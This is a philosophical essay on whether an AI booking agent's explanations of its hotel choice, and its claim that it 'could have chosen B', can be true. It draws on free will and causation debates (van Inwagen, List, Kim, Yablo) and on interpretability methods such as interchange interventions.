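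The philosopher Gary Bartlett argues that Klein's account doesn't save computational theories of experience. Any such account has to specify which dispositions matter. If it requires very few, the sweeping arm may qualify, and perhaps the rock. If it requires many, it may have to include dispositions that depend on parts the run never uses, which would bring back Maudlin's problem.

### Evidence about a choice

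These arguments are about whether *experience* could depend on unused structure. But the traveller wants to know whether the reply is evidence that the model chose A for its quiet street. What the system would have said in other circumstances clearly matters to that question.

Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 50% chance that quiet decided the choice, and that live replies mention quiet in 90% of the cases where it was decisive and 30% of the cases where it wasn't. After hearing a live reply that mentions quiet, the traveller should be 75% confident that quiet was decisive, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The recording mentions quiet in every case, so it should leave the traveller at 50%, even when it happens to be true.

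Maudlin makes the same point about information. A chain in Olympia that hangs slack can still carry information about a trough, because the chain would have moved if the trough had been different. A chain so rusted that it would have snapped instead carries no information, though it hangs just as slack. So someone can accept everything Maudlin says about toothaches and still think a report is worthless unless it would have been different in other circumstances. Even if the experience of Bishop's faulty robot is unchanged, its reports of red are worth no more than the readings of a stuck thermometer.

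However, a report can be sensitive to the prompt without describing what happened on a particular run. Programs often save the result of a calculation and look it up next time, which is called caching. A version of the toy chooser could have "A" and "quieter" saved for the original listings. It would print those saved words when it received the same listings again, and run the full calculation for any others.

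Both versions give the same answers to every prompt, so changing the listings would not reveal the difference between them. But on the original listings, the cached version computes no scores, so "I weighed quiet against price" would be false of that run. A researcher could tell the two apart by swapping the weights for quiet and cheapness inside the program. The ordinary chooser would then pick B and print "cheaper", while the cached version would still pick A and print "quieter".

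## Could the system have chosen otherwise?

The travel agent's reply ended with "I could have chosen B." This claim needs its own test, because there can be a fact about what a system would have reported if it had picked B even if it was never able to pick B. The sceptic also rejects this claim in the second premise. Philosophers have long argued about whether people in a deterministic world can truthfully say they could have chosen otherwise, and many of their arguments apply to a program with little change.

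### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen published the best-known argument that no one could have acted otherwise in a deterministic world in 1975, and developed it in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, everything we do is a consequence of the distant past and the laws of nature. We have no choice about either, so, he argues, we have no choice about their consequences, including our own acts.

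One version relies on two rules. Under Rule Alpha, nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. Under Rule Beta, if nobody has a choice about X, and nobody has a choice about the fact that if X then Y, then nobody has a choice about Y. Let P be the complete state of the world before people existed, L the laws of nature, and A an act someone performs today.

1. If determinism is true, then necessarily, if P and L both hold, A happens.
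2. In other words, necessarily, if P holds, then if L holds, A happens.
3. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about the conditional in step 2.
4. Nobody has a choice about P.
5. By Beta, nobody has a choice about the fact that if L holds, A happens.
6. Nobody has a choice about L.
7. By Beta again, nobody has a choice about A.

For the hotel model, P can be the weights, the prompt and the seed, and L can be the rules of the arithmetic. The argument then applies whether or not physics is deterministic. Step 4 seems at least as plausible for the model as for people, because the model didn't write the listings or pick the seed.

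In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Alpha and Beta can't both be right. Suppose you could toss a coin but don't. You have no choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, or about the fact that it doesn't land tails, because you can't control which side comes up. But you do have a choice about the fact that it lands neither way, because you could toss it. Alpha and Beta together imply that if you have no choice about either of two facts, you have no choice about the combination, so at least one of the rules is wrong. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample to Beta and repaired the argument with a stricter definition of having no choice. Most of the dispute since then has been about what "has a choice" and "could" mean.

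### Compatibilist replies

Compatibilists hold that free will is possible even if determinism is true. An early version of their view is the conditional analysis, which G. E. Moore discussed in 1912. On this analysis, "she could have gone" means "she would have gone if she had chosen to". Beta then fails, because nobody would have changed the past or the laws by choosing to, but she would have gone if she had chosen to. The hotel model easily meets this standard too, because it would have booked B if it had settled on B.

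Keith Lehrer gave the standard counterexample in 1968. Someone offers a man a bowl of red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it, since nothing physically prevents him. But he can't bring himself to choose one, so it seems false that he could have taken one. Similarly, training might produce a model that never picks a hotel above a bar, however cheap or pleasant it is. If a researcher steered this model into choosing B, it would book B, so the conditional is true of it. Yet the model would mislead the traveller by saying "I could have chosen B".

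Some later compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin, replace the single conditional with a group of dispositions, one of which is the disposition to choose in response to reasons. The man with the aversion lacks this disposition when the choice involves red sweets.

Lewis replied to van Inwagen in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). Suppose determinism is true and Lewis's hand is resting on his desk. If he had raised it, either the past would have been different or some law would have been broken. It seems to follow that he could have raised it only if he had the power to change the past or break a law. Lewis argued that compatibilists need only claim that he could have done something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken. This is weaker than the ability to break a law, which somebody would have if they could throw a stone faster than light, because the throw would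 cause an event that the laws forbid. If Lewis had raised his hand, a small miracle would have occurred in his brain shortly beforehand, but raising his hand wouldn't have caused it.

Likewise, someone who says the model could have picked B from the same inputs needn't claim that it can flip bits in its own memory. Helen Beebee has objected that the small miracle might be the decision itself, in which case the agent would be breaking a law of nature after all. Even if Lewis can answer her, his distinction only removes one reason for denying that a system could have acted otherwise. It doesn't show that the system had a choice, because it applies equally to a thermostat, which has none.

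Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett, in *Who's Afraid of Determinism?* (2002), question why we should hold the past exactly fixed. When a golfer misses a short putt and says he could have holed it, we want to know how he does on slightly different putts, because we learn nothing about his ability by imagining the same putt again, atom for atom. Dennett applies the same idea to chess programs on a deterministic computer, and thinks it makes sense to ask whether one of them could have castled.

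This approach handles the sweets example correctly, because the man refuses them under every small variation. It also makes the claim about hotel B testable. When the toy chooser samples, it sometimes picks B from the original listings, so B was possible. Without sampling, it picks B only if the listings or weights change, and it isn't obvious how large a change still counts as small. Taylor and Dennett's approach needs a way to decide which differences to ignore, because if we ignore enough of them, almost anything is possible.

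### Possibility at the level of agency

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions.

- **Intentional agency.** It can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Those states are the difference-making causes of what it does, which roughly means that its actions vary with them.

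A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, while a sleepwalker doesn't. List thinks courts rely on roughly this distinction and don't ask whether the defendant could break the laws of nature.

List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, rejects the conditional analysis because he thinks it weakens the second condition. He wants more than one future to be really possible for the agent, even if physics is deterministic. He argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. Just as many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, many brain states could realise the desire for chocolate together with the belief that there is some in the kitchen. The laws of physics might allow only one future for each exact brain state, but several for that combination of desire and belief.

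Consider a system with only four detailed states, which we can describe more coarsely as follows.

| Detailed state | Next detailed state | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Deciding between A and B |
| 2 | 4 | Deciding between A and B |
| 3 | 3 | Has chosen A |
| 4 | 4 | Has chosen B |

Each detailed state has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic at that level. But the coarser state "deciding between A and B" covers both state 1, which leads to A, and state 2, which leads to B, so even a complete coarse description leaves both outcomes open. For List, the relevant kind of possibility is *agential possibility*, meaning what an agent can do given its beliefs, aims and situation, regardless of its exact detailed state.

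Not every system has alternatives in this sense. If state 2 also led to state 3, "deciding" would have only one successor, and the system could not choose B at either level. But branching is easy to find where there is no choice. For example, "rolling towards a fork in the gully" is a coarse state of a boulder, and from that state the boulder may go left or right.

List avoids attributing choices to boulders by requiring that the coarse description belong to our best explanation of an agent. For example, suppose one taxi driver takes List to Victoria Station and another takes him to King's Cross the next day. A physical account of the two journeys would be extremely complicated, and might never reveal what they have in common. It is much easier to explain them by saying each driver understood where List wanted to go and meant to take him there. Explanations of this kind presuppose that the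 agent had options. A political scientist who explains a vote, for instance, assumes that the voter could have picked another party. List argues that we should provisionally accept as real whatever is indispensable to our best explanations, as long as it is compatible with the rest of science.

He thinks we should apply the same standard to AI, asking whether we have good reasons to explain a system as an agent that chooses, rather than whether its algorithm is deterministic. He treats whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, and cites evidence that they form internal representations of places and times. He also notes that people usually want contrastive explanations of what AI systems do, such as why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction when it could have stopped.

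The system doesn't have to be unpredictable either. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this because they know what he likes, but the choice is still his. List doesn't claim that any current AI system has free will.

List attributes free will to a system only when explaining its behaviour in terms of agency is clearly better than explaining it without. He therefore withholds it from thermostats and chess computers. We can describe a chess computer as considering its moves and choosing the best one, but a rule that leads from each position to the next explains its behaviour equally well without mentioning choice. The toy hotel chooser also fails this test, because its short scoring formula already explains what it picks. A large language model might pass, since "it prefers quiet streets" could usefully explain its bookings, while a list of billions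 of weights would not.

List concedes that, in the chess case, the rule for the next position may have to mention the score that the computer maximises. The rule would then not fully eliminate the language of choice. His test may also make a system's freedom depend on how good our tools are. If researchers found a short mechanical explanation of a language model's bookings, the model would seem to lose its alternatives. List would probably answer that a successful explanation in terms of agency is only evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is only evidence that someone can drive. A better explanation would then show that we had been wrong about the model.

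### Ignorance and luck

One objection to List is that coarse possibility is only ignorance of detail. The four-state system is really in state 1 or state 2. If it is in state 1, it will choose A, and "B is possible" just means we don't know which state it is in.

List replies that "deciding" has two successors regardless of what anyone knows. Discovering that the system is in state 1 reveals something about the detailed level but doesn't show that the coarse state determines the choice. List adds that there may be no most fundamental level. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that there could be an endless hierarchy of levels in which determinism and indeterminism alternate, so no single level would settle whether determinism is true.

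This reply shows that coarse possibility is a real feature of the system, but it doesn't show that people mean coarse possibility when they say "could have". List supports that further claim by arguing that explanations of choice presuppose real options. Gideon Rosen has suggested that such explanations may only need options that the agent *believes* it has. List answers that economists already distinguish the options a person has from the smaller set the person considers. He adds that, on Rosen's suggestion, people would be systematically mistaken whenever they deliberate. If Rosen is right, a model's report that "I could have chosen B" might be true only in the sense that the model treated B as a candidate.

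The other main objection is about luck. If a complete description of an agent's psychology leaves both A and B open, nothing in its psychology explains why it chose A. List replies that three things can be true at once: the agent endorsed A and chose it on that basis, B was possible although the agent didn't endorse it equally, and the agent's intention made the difference.

Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem. If the agent can still choose B once we include the endorsement in the description, it might judge that A is better and then find itself choosing B, which is a loss of control. If it can't, its psychology determines its choice, and List holds that determinism at that level would rule out free will. Kokko borrows List's example of the church reformer Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do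 no other" when he refused to take back his criticisms of the Church. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but not without abandoning his values. Kokko objects that Luther would then have been lucky not to recant.

Kokko proposes separating the options from the process that selects one. The options should be open, in that nothing except the agent's own reasons rules any of them out, but those reasons should determine the selection. For example, a kleptomaniac named Alice steals whenever she is in a shop. She isn't free, because her reasons not to steal make no difference. Van Inwagen holds that people can deliberate about options only if they believe that all of them are open. Kokko replies that people who deliberate expect to end up with one option, and only need to believe that their deliberation will affect which one.

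It therefore matters how state 1 differs from state 2. If the agent has the same beliefs and aims in both, the difference might be a random seed, or the load on a server when A and B are nearly tied. Which hotel the traveller gets is then a matter of luck. If the agent cares more about quiet in state 1 and more about price in state 2, each choice fits its reasons. The coarse description then leaves out the agent's preferences, as Kokko recommends. On his account, "I could have chosen B" means that only the agent's own weighing ruled B out. That would be true of an agent that would have switched to B for a large enough discount, and false of one that never picks a hotel above a bar.

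### Autonomy, ownership and sampling

Other critics think List's conditions are too easy to meet. Gholami and Hosseini (2026), in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that he has described only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without constant human involvement. They reserve "strong free will" for systems that can also revise their ultimate goals in light of values, which they think requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. Moral responsibility, in their view, requires still more, including sensitivity to norms. They think all current AI systems have only functional autonomy, and worry that if these systems are credited with more, developers will escape blame by claiming that the system made the decision.

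List separates free will from moral responsibility too, so he can agree that a booking agent isn't to blame for a bad hotel. His deeper disagreement with Gholami and Hosseini is about where goals come from. They follow Robert Kane in requiring a free agent to be the ultimate source of its own goals, whereas a developer gave the model its goals. List thinks no human could meet this requirement either, since nobody controls everything that shaped their character. Gholami and Hosseini also accuse him of treating descriptions of agency as convenient summaries with no causal role. They seem to misread him, because his third condition requires an agent's beliefs and desires to make a causal difference.

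The dispute over strong free will may not matter much for the hotel reply, because the reply is about whether the model could have picked another hotel, not whether it could have dropped its goal of helping travellers.

An objection in Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) would apply even to this modest claim. Keshet argues that a model isn't choosing between alternatives when it gives different answers to the same prompt, because random sampling varies the answers without making the model their author. In his view, a morally responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and recognise the action as its own. Its thoughts must also mean something to the agent itself, whereas a thermometer reading is about temperature only because people interpret it that way. He concludes that language models don't meet these conditions, and that reasoning models don't either, because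 they generate and rank their intermediate steps statistically.

Keshet is right about sampling, and List and Kokko could both agree with him, since neither thinks that randomness makes a choice free. His claim that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what a model writes is more controversial. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, replies that arguments of this type confuse the training objective with the mechanism that training produces. A network that learns to predict text might do so by building a model of the world and reasoning with it. Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that developers don't use sampling during training, but many current models learn partly by reinforcement from answers they have sampled.

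Keshet's point about ownership is harder to dismiss. He observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, and that it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Some people are inconsistent too, but other people can hold them to what they said.

### Acting for reasons without an alternative

Keshet claims that language models fail even the compatibilist conditions for free will, which don't require indeterminism. The most influential of these conditions came out of a debate about whether responsibility requires alternatives.

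In 1969, Harry Frankfurt described a man called Jones who is about to make a decision. Another man, Black, wants him to decide in a particular way and is ready to make him do so if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones, for his own reasons, makes the decision Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible for his decision even though he could not have decided otherwise.

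Critics such as David Widerker and Kane asked how Black could know what Jones will decide in time to intervene. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example already assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist needn't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones can still decide otherwise. Frankfurt's defenders have designed cases to avoid this dilemma, but philosophers still disagree about whether any succeed.

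John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea behind the example in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Suppose a learner steers a car to the right, and her instructor would have steered it right if she hadn't. She guides the car, but has no power to make it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires only this kind of guidance, in which the process that produces the action is the agent's own and responds to reasons. To test whether it responds to reasons, we hold the process fixed, leave out any backup like the instructor, and ask what action it would have produced if there had been good reasons to act differently.

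Sekatskaya uses their weak version of the test, which an agent passes if, in at least one scenario, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. She argues that current language models plausibly pass. Their developers ask them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims conflict, for example when someone asks for an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel. No fixed rule can settle every such case, so the model has to weigh the aims in context.

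However, the weak test is easy to pass. The toy chooser would pick B if A were noisier, so it passes too if that counts as recognising a reason. Fischer and Ravizza later required an understandable pattern in the reasons that an agent recognises. They also held that a process becomes the agent's own when the agent comes to see itself as the source of its behaviour and as a fair target for praise and blame, which is close to what Keshet means by ownership. A model could therefore respond to reasons without satisfying their full account.

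AI systems often have backups like Black. Some developers put a separate filter between a model and its users to block certain outputs. Suppose a user asks the travel agent for another guest's room number, and the model declines because the guest might be in danger. The developer's filter would have blocked any message that contained a room number, so the user could not have got it whatever the model did. But the filter had nothing to block and played no part in the refusal.

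If the model says "I declined because it might put the guest at risk", its explanation could be true. If it adds "I could have told you", meaning that the number could have reached the user, that claim is false. The model may still have been able to write the number, unless the developer also has a monitor that reads the activations and stops the model before it writes anything.

With the filter on, the user never sees a room number, even if the prompt says that the guest has asked the hotel to share it, so the system looks insensitive to reasons. To test the model's explanation, a researcher would have to switch the filter off. If the model then gave the number when the guest had consented and refused when the guest hadn't, that would be evidence that it refused for the reason it gave.

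### What "I could have chosen B" asserts

The table applies each view to a hotel model that is fixed by its inputs and picked A.

| View | What "I could have chosen B" means | Whether it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Van Inwagen | B was possible given exactly the same past and laws, including the weights, prompt and seed | No |
| Conditional analysis | If the model had settled on B, it would have booked B | Yes, even if it could never have settled on B |
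| Lewis | The model was able to pick B, though a law would have been broken if it had | Determinism doesn't rule it out, but we need a separate account of ability |
| Taylor and Dennett | The model picks B in some conditions that differ only slightly | Yes, if it sometimes picks B with other seeds or trivial rewording |
| List | The model is an agent, and its beliefs, aims and situation left B open | No for the toy chooser; for a language model, it depends on whether we need to explain it as an agent |
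| Kokko | Only the model's own reasons ruled B out | Yes, if better reasons for B would have changed the choice |
| Keshet | B was open to an agent that could have made that choice its own | No |

So the sceptic's second premise is true on van Inwagen's reading, but that reading is so strict that the traveller learns little from it about this particular model. On that reading, the claim that a system could have chosen otherwise is false of every system whose inputs determine its output, whether or not a discount could have changed the booking. Taylor and Dennett's reading and Kokko's are more informative, because someone can check them by rerunning the model with other seeds or a lower price for B.

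For Frankfurt, and for Fischer and Ravizza, the reply could be wrong about whether B was available and still right about why the model chose A. If the developer's software would have replaced any booking at B with one at A, B was never available to the traveller, but the model might still have chosen A because of the quiet street.

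## Do the reasons a system cites make a difference?

"I chose A because it was quieter" can be true even if B was never available, but not if quiet had no effect on the choice. One philosophical argument implies that such reasons never have any effect. The network's arithmetic is enough to produce the words "Hotel A", so a preference for quiet streets seems to play no part in causing them.

### The exclusion argument

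The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this argument as an objection to non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend completely on physical states but aren't identical to them, and still cause things. Suppose Ann raises her hand because she wants to ask a question.

1. **Distinctness.** Ann's desire isn't identical to the state of her neurons, because a different pattern of firing could have realised the same desire.
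2. **Supervenience.** Her desire couldn't have been different unless something physical had been different too.
3. **Closure.** Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So some state of Ann's neurons was enough to make her hand go up, and this is plausibly the state that realised her desire.
4. **Exclusion.** If a state is sufficient for an effect, no distinct state that supervenes on it causes that effect.
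5. So Ann's desire didn't cause her hand to go up.

Exclusion is the most disputed premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states it as the principle that an event can't have more than one sufficient cause. Kim allows an exception for overdetermination, as when two members of a firing squad hit their victim at once, but it would be strange if every human action involved such a coincidence. The argument's conclusion is a form of epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states are by-products with no effects of their own. In the nineteenth century, Thomas Huxley compared mental states to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does nothing to move the train.

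Each premise has a counterpart for a language model. Many patterns of activations could realise a preference for quiet, and the preference couldn't change unless the weights or activations did. Closure is more secure for a model than for a brain, where it is a hypothesis about physics. Given the weights, the seed and the activations for every token at one layer, the software computes everything that follows, and no step in the calculation is defined in terms of a preference. Exclusion then implies that the preference for quiet didn't cause the model to pick A.

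If the argument is sound, the model's explanation is false whatever happens inside the model, and so is every similar explanation a person gives. Nobody would need to study the model to find this out. Kim thought beliefs and desires do have effects, and he avoided the conclusion by denying that they are distinct from physical states. Someone could likewise say that the model's preference on this occasion is identical to a certain pattern of activations. But that exact pattern might never occur again, so it wouldn't explain why the same model also picks quiet hotels in other cities.

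### Causes that are too specific

In 1992, Stephen Yablo replied to this kind of argument with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at all red things and nothing else. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. Being crimson was sufficient for the peck, and being red supervenes on being crimson, so exclusion implies that the target's redness didn't cause the peck. Yablo thinks redness is the better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too. A cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with as much detail as the effect requires and no more.

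The hotel listing has the same structure, since "quiet side street" is only one way to describe a quiet hotel. Suppose the model would also have picked A if the listing had said "silent courtyard", but would have picked B if it had said "busy main road". Then the model was responding to the description of A as quiet, not to the exact words. If the model would not have picked A with "silent courtyard", it was responding to particular words, and its explanation is misleading. A researcher can check this by paraphrasing the listing.

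List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn Yablo's idea into a definition. A state F makes a difference to an effect G if two counterfactuals are true:

- **Presence.** If F were present, G would be present.
- **Absence.** If F were absent, G would be absent.

They give the example of a drug that cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. The difference-making cause is that the dose was at least 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the presence condition, because 100 mg would not have worked. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition, because 200 mg would also have worked.

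The toy hotel chooser gives A a mark of 0.8 for quiet, and would pick A at any mark above 0.6 if everything else stayed the same. "A's mark was above 0.6" meets both conditions, while "A's mark was exactly 0.8" fails the absence condition. "A was quieter than B" only requires a mark above 0.3. It fails the presence condition because the chooser would have picked B at 0.5, so strictly the program should print "quieter by enough" instead.

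To get this result, List and Menzies have to change Lewis's theory of counterfactuals slightly. Lewis treats the actual world as closer to itself than any other world, so "if F were present, G would be present" is automatically true whenever F and G are both present. List and Menzies count worlds with minor differences as equally close. Which differences are minor depends on the context. For example, if hotels' marks never varied by more than 0.1, "A was quieter than B" would meet the presence condition after all.

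### One preference, two realisations

Suppose two patterns of activations, P1 and P2, can each realise the model's preference for quiet, and the pattern on this run is P1. The model picks hotel A with either pattern, and the cheaper hotel B if it has no preference for quiet.

The preference meets both conditions, because the model picks A with it and B without it. P1 meets the presence condition but not the absence condition, because if P1 had been absent, P2 would have realised the preference and the model would still have picked A. So although P1 was sufficient for the choice, the preference, not P1, made the difference. If causes are difference-makers, the exclusion premise is false.

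The load on a busy server changes how numbers are rounded, which changes the activations but seldom the top token. This produces something like P1 and P2. At most steps, then, the exact activations aren't what makes the difference to the top token.

List and Menzies use a similar example from neuroscience that James Woodward had discussed earlier. Richard Andersen's team recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for a target. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Many different sequences of firing have the same average rate, so a monkey could have had the same intention, and reached for the same target, with a different sequence.

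This result depends on how the system works, as the table shows for a model that actually has P1.

| Choice with P1 | Choice with P2 | Choice with neither | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | The preference, but not P1 |
| A | B | B | P1, and possibly the preference too |
| A | A | A | Neither |

In the middle row, the choice depends on how the network realises the preference. If P2 could just as easily have occurred, only P1 made the difference, because the preference didn't reliably lead to A. If P2 would have required a larger change, both P1 and the preference made the difference. List and Menzies conclude that pure reasoning can't settle whether a lower-level cause rules out a higher-level one, or the reverse. The answer varies from system to system. (List relies on the same definition when he makes causal control a condition of free will.) In the last row, the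 model would have picked A anyway, perhaps because A was at the top of the list, and its explanation is false.

The verdict that P1 makes no difference also assumes that P2 would have taken its place. If a researcher removes P1 by setting the activations to zero, the preference may disappear as well. The model then picks B, and P1 seems to have made the difference. Woodward's interventionist approach removes the ambiguity by requiring us to specify the change. Changing P1 to P2 leaves the choice the same, while changing P1 to zero reverses it. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises other objections to their account. He develops a rival theory from Yablo's work and questions whether the exclusion principle is false for difference-makers.

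### Sensitivity and control

Woodward also observes that some effects depend on their causes only in very particular circumstances, and he contrasts two examples from Lewis. In the first, someone fires a large bullet at a person at point-blank range. The shot would still have killed the victim if the circumstances had been somewhat different. In the second, Lewis writes a letter that gets one candidate a job, so a rival takes a job in a distant city, marries someone she meets there and has descendants. Without the letter, those descendants would never have lived, or died. But people are reluctant to say that the letter caused their deaths, because many small changes would have broken the connection.

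A model's choice of hotel can depend on quiet in a fragile way. If hotels A and B were almost tied, quiet might have made the difference, but a change in the server's load or the hotel's name might have cancelled its effect. "Because it was quieter" would then be a true explanation of this booking but wouldn't help much in predicting the next one.

John Campbell's idea of a control variable describes the opposite case. Changing a control variable has large, specific and systematic effects on the outcome, as turning the volume knob on a radio does. Campbell argues that a psychological variable can play this role in a system where no physical variable does, even if physics is deterministic.

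In the toy chooser, the weight on quiet is a control variable. At a temperature of 0.1, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, while lowering the weight on cheapness to match, raises the chance of A from 27% to 55%, 80% and 93%. In a language model, the strength of the preference might be spread across thousands of activations, so changing any one of them would have no regular effect on the bookings.

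### Is difference-making really causation?

Low air pressure causes both a barometer's fall and the storm that often follows. We might still say that if the barometer hadn't fallen, there would have been no storm, so this kind of dependence doesn't seem to be *sufficient* for causation. List and Menzies reply that their definition excludes backtracking counterfactuals, which reason from an effect back to its cause. If someone held the needle still, the storm would come anyway. Similarly, a researcher might find activations that differ between quiet and noisy hotels and that predict the model's choices. If changing those activations has no effect on what the model picks, they don't cause its choices, just as the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

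Dependence can also be trivial. If "the model prefers quiet" just means it tends to pick quiet hotels, its choices depend on its preference by definition, and citing the preference explains very little. To make a causal claim, we need to identify the preference by something other than the choices it is supposed to explain, such as a state inside the network.

Dependence also doesn't seem to be *necessary* for causation. In cases of preemption, a backup cause would have produced the same effect. Suppose the travel agent's software checks early in the run whether the model has a preference about noise. If it finds none, it will book the hotel at the top of the list, which happens to be A. This time it finds a preference and switches the backup off, and the model picks A for its quiet street. Without the preference, the software would have booked A anyway, so the absence condition fails even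 though the preference was surely the cause.

Lewis's early answer was that a cause can be linked to its effect by a chain of dependences. Once the backup is off, the booking depends on the model's later steps, and those steps depend on the preference. But some causes have no such chain. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, the bottle would still have broken if her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, because Billy's was right behind. More recent theories use structural equations and hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. Given that fact, the bottle wouldn't have broken without Suzy's throw. For the travel agent, this means keeping the backup off while asking what the model would have done without its preference. Philosophers still disagree about which facts we may hold fixed.

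List and Menzies set preemption aside, but they explain why P1 and the preference aren't rival causes of this kind. Two members of a firing squad are independent, so we can ask what would have happened if only one had fired. But P1 is one way of having the preference, so we can't ask what would have happened if P1 had been present without it.

Kim rejects this whole approach because he thinks that mental causation requires "generation, or effective production", which is stronger than counterfactual dependence. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained clearly what production is. One suggestion is that a cause produces its effect if the effect would follow it in a wide range of circumstances, but this wrongly implies that a man who takes contraceptive pills causes himself not to become pregnant.

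If production means passing on energy or force, as some philosophers hold, it leaves out ordinary causes. Jonathan Schaffer points out that pulling a gun's trigger releases a catch but doesn't push the bullet. Requiring production may also rule out too many higher-level causes. Electric charge moving through transistors is sufficient for everything a computer does, so if lower-level production excluded higher-level causes, activations wouldn't cause the model's words either. Block has raised this type of objection against Kim, who replies that a higher-level state keeps its causal power if it is identical to its lower-level basis. For a preference that either P1 or P2 could realise, this again raises the difficulty of finding a single basis.

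A critic might instead say that proportionality is only a standard for good explanations. On this view, the target's being crimson did cause the peck, and the only problem with saying "because it was crimson" is that it wrongly suggests the pigeon would have ignored scarlet. List and Menzies mention this false suggestion as a reason to prefer "red", so the criticism has some force. But a critic who counts both red and crimson as causes has given up the exclusion premise. Whether the pigeon would peck at scarlet is also a fact about the pigeon, not about what we find helpful to say. And even if proportionality is only a standard for explanations, it applies here because the traveller asked for one.

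### Swapping representations between runs

To test whether a preference made the difference in a real network, researchers need to find the state that realises it and change that state. The leading framework for this is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to explain what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. Roughly, we must be able to match the algorithm's variables to parts of the system so that intervening on the variables and intervening on the matching parts have corresponding results.

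The main tool is the interchange intervention. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that the model works out how quiet A is and then weighs this against price.

1. Run the model on the original listings. It picks A.
2. Run it on listings that put A on a busy main road, and save the activations that supposedly represent how quiet A is.
3. Run it on the original listings again, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones and let the rest of the computation continue.
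4. Compare the result with what the hypothetical algorithm would do after the same swap. Here it would pick B.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of prompts. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps where the network matches the algorithm. If the listings also differ in price, the test can show whether the swap carries over only the information about quiet.

Networks rarely keep each variable in its own activation, which makes the swap harder. Suppose one activation holds quiet plus cheapness and another holds quiet minus cheapness. For hotel A, with marks of 0.8 for quiet and 0.2 for cheapness, the activations are 1.0 and 0.6. To lower quiet to 0.5 without changing cheapness, the researcher has to set the activations to 0.7 and 0.3. Overwriting only one of them would change both quiet and cheapness. So researchers train a mapping that converts the activations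 into new coordinates, make the swap there, and convert the result back. In this example, the mapping only has to rotate and rescale the coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that takes in two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs are of the same type (both matched or both mismatched). A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find groups of individual neurons that corresponded to these steps, but they found a correspondence after rotating the coordinates.

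### When every algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted mappings, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it, given fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activations at each layer would produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to contain the algorithm.

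The result is possible because the activations retain everything about the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can compute what the algorithm would do after each swap, then supply activations that make the network do the same. The success then comes from the mapping and reveals little about how the network works. Putnam's labelling of a rock had a similar flaw, but this version is more troubling because the network also passes tests of what happens under interventions.

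Sutter and colleagues used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences about who receives something. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the answer should be "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With flexible mappings, it fitted models of every size with 100% accuracy even before training, when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. Rotations and similar linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

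One proposed restriction is to allow only linear mappings, on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that required a non-linear mapping, but researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in smaller networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear mappings that can't lengthen the vectors they act on, which stops a mapping from magnifying a faint signal. Even so, more than one mapping may fit the same network and algorithm.

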